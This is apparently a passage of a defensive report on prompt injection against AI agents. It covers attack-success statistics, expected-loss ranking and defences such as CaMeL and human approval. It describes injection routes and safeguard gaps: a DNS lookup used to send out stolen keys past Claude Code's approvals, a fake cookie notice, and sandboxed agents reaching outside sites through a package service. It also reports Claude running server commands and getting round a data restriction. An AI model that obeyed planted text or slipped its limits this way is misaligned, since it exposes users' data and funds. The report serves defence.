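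Gray Swan ran a larger contest in March and April 2025, in which participants could attack either as the user or through planted text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, all since superseded. The table shows the share of sessions in which the attacker succeeded.

| What the attacker achieved | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
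| Leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content, such as malicious code | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action through a tool | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All attacks | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap was widest for actions, where indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones. Participants chose their own methods, so some of the gap may come from differences in the people and scenarios behind each type of attack. *FinVault* tested financial agents only with direct attacks, so it may miss the larger part of their risk.

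The 27 percent can't be compared with the 3 percent in the later contest, because Zou, Lin and colleagues divided successes by sessions and Dziemian and colleagues divided them by attempts. Per attempt, the success rate was 3.4 percent in the earlier contest (about 62,000 of 1.8 million) and 3.2 percent in the later one, so it would be wrong to conclude from the headline rates that agents became many times safer within a year.

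### The b3 benchmark

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, compared models by freezing an agent at the moment an attack reaches it. They built ten such situations, each with three levels of protection, and turned them into an online game. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers kept the 210 strongest and ran them against 34 models, scoring each attack from 0 to 1 by how fully it achieved its aim.

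Mostly the same models did best and worst when the protection changed, but not when the attacker's target changed. A model that was good at refusing to reveal its hidden instructions could be worse at resisting a planted request to call a tool. An overall score could therefore be misleading, so a bank choosing a model for a payment agent should look at the results for tool calls, and a company building a document assistant should look at those for altered answers.

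In b3, Bazinska and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answers made most models safer, except for the smallest ones. Zou, Lin and colleagues had found no consistent benefit, but Bazinska and colleagues compared more models with reasoning switched on and off, so their result deserves more weight. A company still can't assume it applies to a particular model.

b3 puts the planted document straight into the prompt, so it tests whether the model adopts a false claim but not whether a retrieval system would have found the document. *PoisonedRAG* and the studies that followed it are better evidence for retrieval systems because they included the retrieval step.

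### Results in newer system cards

AI developers now report prompt injection tests in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes results from the Claude Opus 5 card. The results are the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds on Gray Swan's attack benchmark.

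| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5 percent within 15 attempts for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was 20.0 percent in the test where Opus 5's was 2.0 percent, so the two tests evidently differed, and Astra's rate can't be compared directly with Opus 5's. A rough comparison is possible through Sol, which took both tests. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's and Opus 5's was a tenth, which suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant.

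Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer-use agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A bank whose customers may try to cheat it should therefore test direct attacks separately from injection.

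Direct attacks still succeed less often than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes this pattern for GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra failed in 0.01 percent of direct attacks and 0.21 percent of indirect ones.

The type of agent can matter as much as the model. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer screen with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, VentureBeat gives an attack success rate of 31.5 percent without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them.

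No attacks succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent across 129 scenarios. The Decoder's headline about this result, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is too strong. Opus 4.8 had already blocked every attack in 129 environments with safeguards on and extended thinking off. If each scenario counts as one trial, an agent that fails 1 percent of the time would still have about a 27 percent chance of a perfect score.

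Planted text in repositories can still work against coding agents, despite the low rates for coding. Some of the attacks on Codex in *Beyond the Payload* succeeded far more often. The 0DIN attack used an ordinary error message, which a test based on obviously hostile instructions would not cover.

OpenAI also tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. When the models had no instructions on when to ask for confirmation, unauthorised transactions were the most common failure for all four. With those instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent, which put them third behind data leaks (8.8 percent) and unauthorised messages (8.4 percent). Because a single control can change the ranking this much, a team should redo its ranking whenever it adds one.

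### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 contest, *p* was 0.5 percent. If an attacker can send 100 emails, the formula puts the chance that at least one succeeds at 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent.

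Attempts are independent if an attacker can't use the result of one to predict the next. Published results for repeated attempts show that they often aren't independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes a Gray Swan test with much stronger attacks than the contest average. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.6 come from Schneier and VentureBeat.

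| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent always ignores planted text on 99 of 100 kinds of task and follows it half the time on the last. Its average failure rate is 0.5 percent, but if an attacker picked one kind of task at random and tried it 100 times, the chance of at least one success would be only about 1 percent. An attacker who knew which task was weak would almost certainly succeed within ten attempts. Because the same average can correspond to very different risks, a team should ask for results by scenario.

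The number of attempts an attacker gets also depends on the setting. A stranger can email an expense agent every day, but a planted web page can work only when someone asks a related question. A malicious package with an installation script may need to be installed only once, since the attack doesn't depend on manipulating the model.

Contest rates also don't show how often agents in ordinary use get hijacked, because in the contest every text was hostile and the agent always read it. The survey of the open web cited earlier found about one planted instruction for every 78,000 addresses. Suppose an agent opens 1,000 web pages a day and follows 0.5 percent of the planted instructions it reads. It would read about five a year and follow one roughly every 43 years. By the formula, someone who sent the same agent 100 hostile messages would have a 39 percent chance of hijacking it at least once.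 Most of the risk to this agent would come from people who target it, and a contest can't measure how many of them there are.

### Why incident counts mislead

Public incident collections are poorly suited to finding the most common vector, because counting their entries would give a laboratory scan the same weight as a theft. One entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026), records that an automated scanner tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model with 256 injection attempts and the model passed 253. Nobody attacked a working system, and the entry doesn't concern any particular type of agent. The AI Incident Database includes the AIXBT theft, and the OECD's records include researchers' findings about Agentforce and Copilot Studio.

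Company disclosures have other gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a data restriction. Anthropic groups the cases by behaviour and doesn't name the organisations affected, partly at their request. This protects systems that may still be vulnerable, but outsiders can't sort the cases by setting or tell whether another report describes the same event. Developers that disclose more will appear to have more incidents.

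The biases differ between settings. Cryptocurrency dominates the known payment cases because anyone can see a theft on a public blockchain, while a bank that loses money through an agent may never announce it. Malicious packages and plugins stay in public registries, where security companies look for them, and many of those companies sell protection for coding agents. Retrieval attacks leave few traces, so the known cases come mostly from researchers. Microsoft's count of hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons is unusual because it covers attempts by real businesses.

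Multi-agent cases are easy to classify as something else. The Bankr theft took money from a wallet but also depended on one bot obeying another, so someone compiling incidents could count it as a payment attack, a multi-agent attack or both.

Incident reports are therefore good evidence that a particular attack can happen and poor evidence of which attack happens most.

### An expected-loss example

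Frequency, success and cost can be combined into one figure:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

The following numbers are invented and describe no real company. They cover one vector in each setting.

| Setting and vector | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment: false bank details in an invoice | 50 | 2% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
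| Coding: malicious package | 0.5 | 40% | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Retrieval: planted web page | 1,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Multi-agent: false report from one agent to another | 10 | 50% | $6,000 | $30,000 |

The planted web page is the most common attack, and the false report succeeds most often. The malicious package has the highest expected loss, but its 40 percent chance of success is a guess about a rare event. At 10 percent, its expected loss would fall to $25,000 and it would rank third.

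Recovering stolen money can also change the ranking. If the bank could recover three-quarters of each wrong payment, the loss per success would fall to $15,000 and the invoice attack would drop from second place to last. If the agent paid in cryptocurrency, the attack would probably stay in second place, because the company could rarely reverse a transfer.

An average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. With these numbers, the malicious package would cost $500,000 in about one year out of five and nothing in the others. A large company could absorb that loss, but a small one might go bankrupt, so it should rank the package first even if another attack had a higher expected loss. Teams should probably write down a low and a high estimate for each number, and trust the ranking only where it stays the same across both.

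### A ranking for each setting

For payment and trading agents, text that triggers or alters a payment should come first. It has cost people real money, and in the 2025 contest, indirect attacks succeeded most often when the goal was a prohibited action. False memories worked better in experiments, but they come second because those experiments used test networks and simulated tasks. Stolen operator logins can be just as costly, although ordinary account security already addresses them. False prices come last because we lack measurements of them, but a trading firm whose agent reads only market data should put them first.

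For coding agents, malicious packages, plugins and updates rank above instructions planted in repositories because they can reach many more computers. Better models will reduce the threat from planted instructions but leave the threat from malicious components largely unchanged. The order would differ for a company that installs only reviewed components but often asks agents to run strangers' projects. Package names invented by models rank third because few attackers seem to have registered them.

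The top threat to a retrieval system depends on what the assistant can read and whether it can send data out. If it reads outside messages alongside private files and can send data out, planted text that makes it leak those files ranks first. If it can only display plain answers, planted documents that change those answers rank first. Files shared too widely inside the company may cause more leaks than either attack, but usually only to other employees. Recovering text from stored vectors ranks last in most systems because the same database often holds the original passages.

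In multi-agent pipelines, the leading vector is a false report that starts in outside content and reaches a more powerful agent, especially one that can't see the original record. Explicit instructions from other agents seem to be becoming less of a problem. OpenAI tested its models with a message board that contained improper requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Impostor agents rank lower for now because most of the evidence for them comes from lists of possible threats.

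| Setting | Leading vector | Typical entry point | Worst action | Reversibility | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and trading agents | Text that triggers or alters a payment | Public message, email or invoice | Emptying an account or wallet | Sometimes possible for cards; rarely for blockchain transfers | Strong that it works: real thefts and experiments. Weak on how often banks are affected |
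| Coding agents | Malicious or compromised component | Package registry, plugin or update | Stealing release credentials and sending customers a tampered product | The company can revoke credentials and withdraw the release, but can't recover copied secrets | Strong: real incidents with known causes. Many figures on reach come from security vendors |
| Retrieval systems | Planted document or message | Email, shared file, web form or web page | Sending out private files, or giving a false answer that someone acts on | The company can delete the document, but can't recall leaked data | Strong that real products had the flaw. Weak on actual victims |
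| Multi-agent pipelines | False report passed to a more powerful agent | Outside content read by the least resistant agent | Anything the most powerful agent can do | Depends on that agent's action | Moderate: several experiments and one clear theft, which also counts as a payment attack |

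## Choosing and testing controls

Once a company knows which attack vectors matter most, it can make the model harder to mislead, limit what a misled model can do, or both. Suppose a receipt contains a planted instruction to pay a stranger. A better-trained model is more likely to ignore it. A payment system that sends money only to employees' registered accounts will reject the payment even if the model follows the instruction.

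### Training the model or limiting the system

Developers train models to give outside text less authority than the user's request, and their system cards suggest that models are getting better at resisting instructions in that text. The published results don't separate the effect of this training from other differences between the models, but customers benefit from the improvement whatever its cause.

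Training also helps where nobody can write a precise rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues mainly for limits but concedes that a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context in ways that formal policies can't express.

The paper's main argument is that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Ordinary software outside the model then checks every action the model requests against a written policy. People can read and analyse that policy before anything goes wrong. If they tighten it, they can be sure it still forbids everything it forbade before. Retraining gives no such assurance, as Claude Opus 5.5's greater tendency to follow malicious instructions shows.

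*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) notes that attackers who adapt to a published filter or training method have generally got past it.

The position paper also examines eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Claude Code and Devin, and finds that in all of them information flowed somewhere it shouldn't have. In one case, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a common network-testing command. An attacker could use that command's address lookup to send out stolen keys, so one overlooked command can defeat a limit. Because the researchers chose the eleven cases themselves, the cases don't show what share of all attacks such limits would stop.

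Some critics argue that capable agents will always find such gaps, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports them. OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes with restricted internet access, but they exchanged messages and reached outside sites through a shared service for fetching software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete limits, because the package service could make requests for the agents that they couldn't make directly. That is probably right, but the same explanation would fit any failed sandbox. A company needs to find every gap in its own system, and it has a much better chance of doing so with an agent that has three tools than with one that can use a whole computer.

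A company should choose a robust model, since this takes little engineering, and then limit what the model can do, assuming it will sometimes fail. The model's judgement matters most when the harm is a false answer, because there may be no action to block.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps an agent's plan separate from the outside text it reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the paper's example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request like this:

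1. A *privileged model* reads the user's request but none of the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes with labels recording where they came from and who may read them.
3. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address and the name.
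4. The interpreter gives both values the same labels as the notes, because they came from the notes.
5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is known and trusted, it sends the email. If not, it can ask the user.

If an attacker edits the notes to add an instruction to delete files, nothing happens, because the program has no deletion step and the quarantined model can't add one. The attacker might instead get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. This would have worked against Willison's earlier design, which separated the two models but did not label the data. CaMeL can stop it at step 5 because the address is labelled as coming from an untrusted file.

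CaMeL therefore guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the plan, although it can affect which planned branches the program takes. Protecting the values used in each step depends on policies that someone has to write and maintain.

The labels can also miss a leak. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program actually changes it. If a variable stays the same because an account balance is high, it can reveal that the balance is high while still being labelled "public". An outsider would probably struggle to get the privileged model to write such a program, but the flaw means CaMeL's data protection is not a mathematical guarantee.

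### What the separation costs

CaMeL blocks some legitimate work. Researchers usually measure this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, office and chat tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67 percent for the original system. Two groups have since rerun CaMeL on harmless tasks and found lower completion rates. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, and *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with a competing design.

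| Test | Harmless tasks CaMeL completed |
|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 49 of 97 (51%) |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) |

*SecureClaw* also ran 629 attacks against CaMeL, and none succeeded. The paper's own system completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, but its developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and had an interest in the result. In the other test, 22 of CaMeL's 48 failures came from plans that didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger planning model might fix many of those.

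The policies appear to reduce task completion more than the separation itself does. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. *SPA* (2026), a later system that also plans before it reads, completed 53.0 percent of AgentDojo tasks without control over data flow and 29.0 percent with it. Without the control, four of 949 attacks succeeded, all on a single banking task; with it, none did. A company might therefore apply strict data rules to payments and looser ones to reading a calendar.

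### What a fixed plan leaves open

CaMeL doesn't check whether an answer is true. If an employee asks for the fraud-reporting number and the quarantined model reads a page planted with a false number, CaMeL will display that number without breaking any policy. It may also show her a summary that repeats the attacker's instructions, which she might then follow herself.

This design also trusts the user's request, so a dishonest bank customer, or a link like SearchLeak's that submits a request in the victim's name, can influence the plan directly. Kolluri and colleagues note that such designs also trust the tools, so they don't protect against a malicious tool description.

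Tallam and Miller add that a program can leak a secret through its behaviour. If it fetches a page once for every item on a confidential list, whoever runs the page can learn the list's length by counting the requests.

Some ordinary tasks don't fit a fixed plan. If the user asks an agent to do everything on a list in an email, the privileged model can't plan the steps because it can't read the list.

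### Later designs

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, handles such tasks by letting the planner open outside text when it needs to. Once the planner has done so, FIDES treats its decisions as untrusted and restricts its later actions. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid opening text unnecessarily.

*CaMeLoT* checks the whole plan before any of it runs. Suppose a security team requires the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached that step, whereas *CaMeLoT* rejects the plan at the start and returns it to the planner for repair. *CaMeLoT* can check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The others depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently open a file.

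Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer screen because it can't predict what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for likely events, such as a cookie notice. Their agent kept up to 57 percent of leading models' performance. An attacker could still put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent would click it because the plan included closing cookie notices.

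An attack can also succeed through the messages agents pass to each other, even when each agent is secure on its own. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a pipeline of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a recipient named Julie. An instruction planted in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data. The orchestrator then included it in a message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

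Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two may mean that few of the benchmark's attacks were designed to cross between agents.

Garby and colleagues instead built an agent on a small programming language with machine-checked proofs of how labels spread. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on banking tasks, and the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks. The proofs don't establish that the policy itself is right.

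*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers who accept that secure designs will prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That limitation is reasonable for an agent that pays invoices, because its steps rarely change. It is much harder to accept for a coding agent, which often can't choose its next step until it has read the last error.

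### When to ask a person

Many agents ask for approval before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues measured how much an agent can reduce these requests by tracking where its data came from. The table shows their results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model. The middle column gives the total requests across all tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Requests for approval | Tasks completed with no request |
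|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Tracks data and asks only when a policy check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

These results make the drawbacks of CaMeL and similar designs look smaller. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies allowed the protected agent no approvals but compared it with an unprotected agent that effectively had unlimited approvals. An unprotected agent that had to ask for approval each time would also finish few tasks by itself.

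Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of answering ten requests. This is convenient, but if an attacker has added an eleventh job and the user misses it, the agent will do that too without asking. This approach makes sense for a short message the user will read in full, but much less so for a long document or anything involving payments.

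To make a real decision, the person approving an agent's action needs to see the exact action, where its important values came from and whether she can undo it. For example, a request to pay a supplier should show the amount, the full account number, and that this number came from an email received that morning and differs from the one in the supplier register. Ordinary software should write this message, because a misled model could describe the payment as routine.

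People are less likely to read approval requests carefully when they get many of them. Suppose an employee gets 40 requests a day and one in 5,000 is an attack. She will see an attack about once every 125 working days, after approving thousands of legitimate requests. Even experts have lapses. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

The measurements cover agents' behaviour better than people's. OpenAI's tests of confirmation instructions measured what the models did but not how people answered, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would always make the right decision. A company can measure its own reviewers by occasionally including a harmless test request they should reject.

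Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of control. The agent could read public or openly shared data without asking. It would ask before changing something in the user's own workspace if any value came from an untrusted source. Sending email or money would require full policy checks and multi-factor approval. They claim that similar schemes preserve over 90 percent of legitimate work and block all simulated attacks, but they cite a general guide to access control, which is weak evidence about agents. The three levels are still a sensible starting point because they save people's attention for actions that are hard to undo.

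### Which control comes first in each setting

A company should pay first for the control that limits the most damage even when the model has failed.

| Setting | First control | Why it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and trading agents | Limits on payees and amounts that the agent can't change | A payment has few fields, so ordinary software can check all of them |
| Coding agents | An isolated workspace with few credentials and restricted network access | The agent has to run unfamiliar code, so nobody can approve every effect in advance |
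| Retrieval systems that can send data out | Blocking automatic images, links and other outgoing routes | This works even if the model has followed a planted instruction |
| Retrieval systems that only display answers | Restricting who can edit the sources for important questions | There is no action to block |
| Multi-agent pipelines | Fixed message formats, with the user's task attached to each request | Free text lets one agent's mistake become another's instruction |

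How a company should spend its security budget depends on which harmful actions the agent can take. For an invoice agent, a month of engineering could provide a spending cap and a nearly complete check on where money goes. The company should then spend on confirming changes to bank details, since a false entry in the supplier register would pass that check. A trading agent can lose money through permitted trades, so it next needs an independent source of prices.

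A month spent securing a coding agent's workspace would limit the damage from both planted instructions and malicious packages. It would do little about a bad change that a colleague later accepts, so the next spending should go to package approval and tests of how the finished program behaves.

A retrieval system may need more staff time than software, because someone has to decide which page is authoritative and keep it up to date. If users have different access rights, checking permissions before the search is just as urgent. In a pipeline, the next expense is having a strong model reread the original documents before any serious action. The company pays for this check on every task, so it should decide which actions justify the cost.

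### A test plan

The tests should follow the map of the agent, with at least one attack for every path from outside text to a consequential action or a false answer. A team can organise the work in five steps:

1. **Attack each path from its entry point.** For the expense agent, the team would send a hostile email, attach a hostile receipt and plant a false note. Testers should know which controls are in place, because a determined attacker will adapt to them.
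2. **Test each limit without the model.** The team submits the harmful action directly, such as a payment to an unregistered account, and checks that the system rejects it. This shows what happens if an injection succeeds, and the team doesn't have to find one that works.
3. **Repeat every test that involves a model.** *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) points out that agents don't always behave the same way, which makes them harder to test than ordinary software.
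4. **Run ordinary tasks with and without each control.** The team counts completed tasks, wrongful refusals and requests for approval.
5. **Retest after any change of model, tool or permission.** A new model requires the repeated tests again, for both attacks and ordinary tasks. A new tool or permission may also create a path, so the team has to update the map first.

The number of repetitions determines how much a clean result proves. Reversing the formula for repeated attempts gives the highest success rate *p* that would still produce no successes in *n* runs at least 5 percent of the time:

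(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

| Runs with no successful attack | Success rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

These figures apply only to the attacks the team tried, and only if the runs were independent. A team that tests one email three hundred times learns little about how the agent would handle a differently worded one. It is usually better to try many different attacks first and then repeat the ones that came closest to working.

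Step 4 matters because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Before testing, a team should set the loss it will accept, for example no more than 5 of 100 ordinary claims. Otherwise it may keep a control that staff will soon bypass.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose measuring how long it takes to contain an attack. The team could make a harmless test payment without warning and measure how long someone takes to notice it and stop the agent.

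### Signs of an unfinished threat model

A threat model probably needs more work if any of these is true:

- A consequential action has no named owner, so nobody is responsible for deciding whether the agent still needs it.
- The team listed an entry point but never sent a hostile test through it.
- A limit exists only in the agent's prompt.
- A credential allows more than the task requires, and nobody can explain why.
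- A path's only defence is human approval, and nobody knows how many requests the reviewer gets each day.
- The test results give attack success rates but not the number of ordinary tasks that failed.
- The agent has gained a tool, a permission or a new model since the team last updated the map.
- Every path starts with an attacker, so the map has no entry for an agent that exceeds its authority while trying to finish its job.
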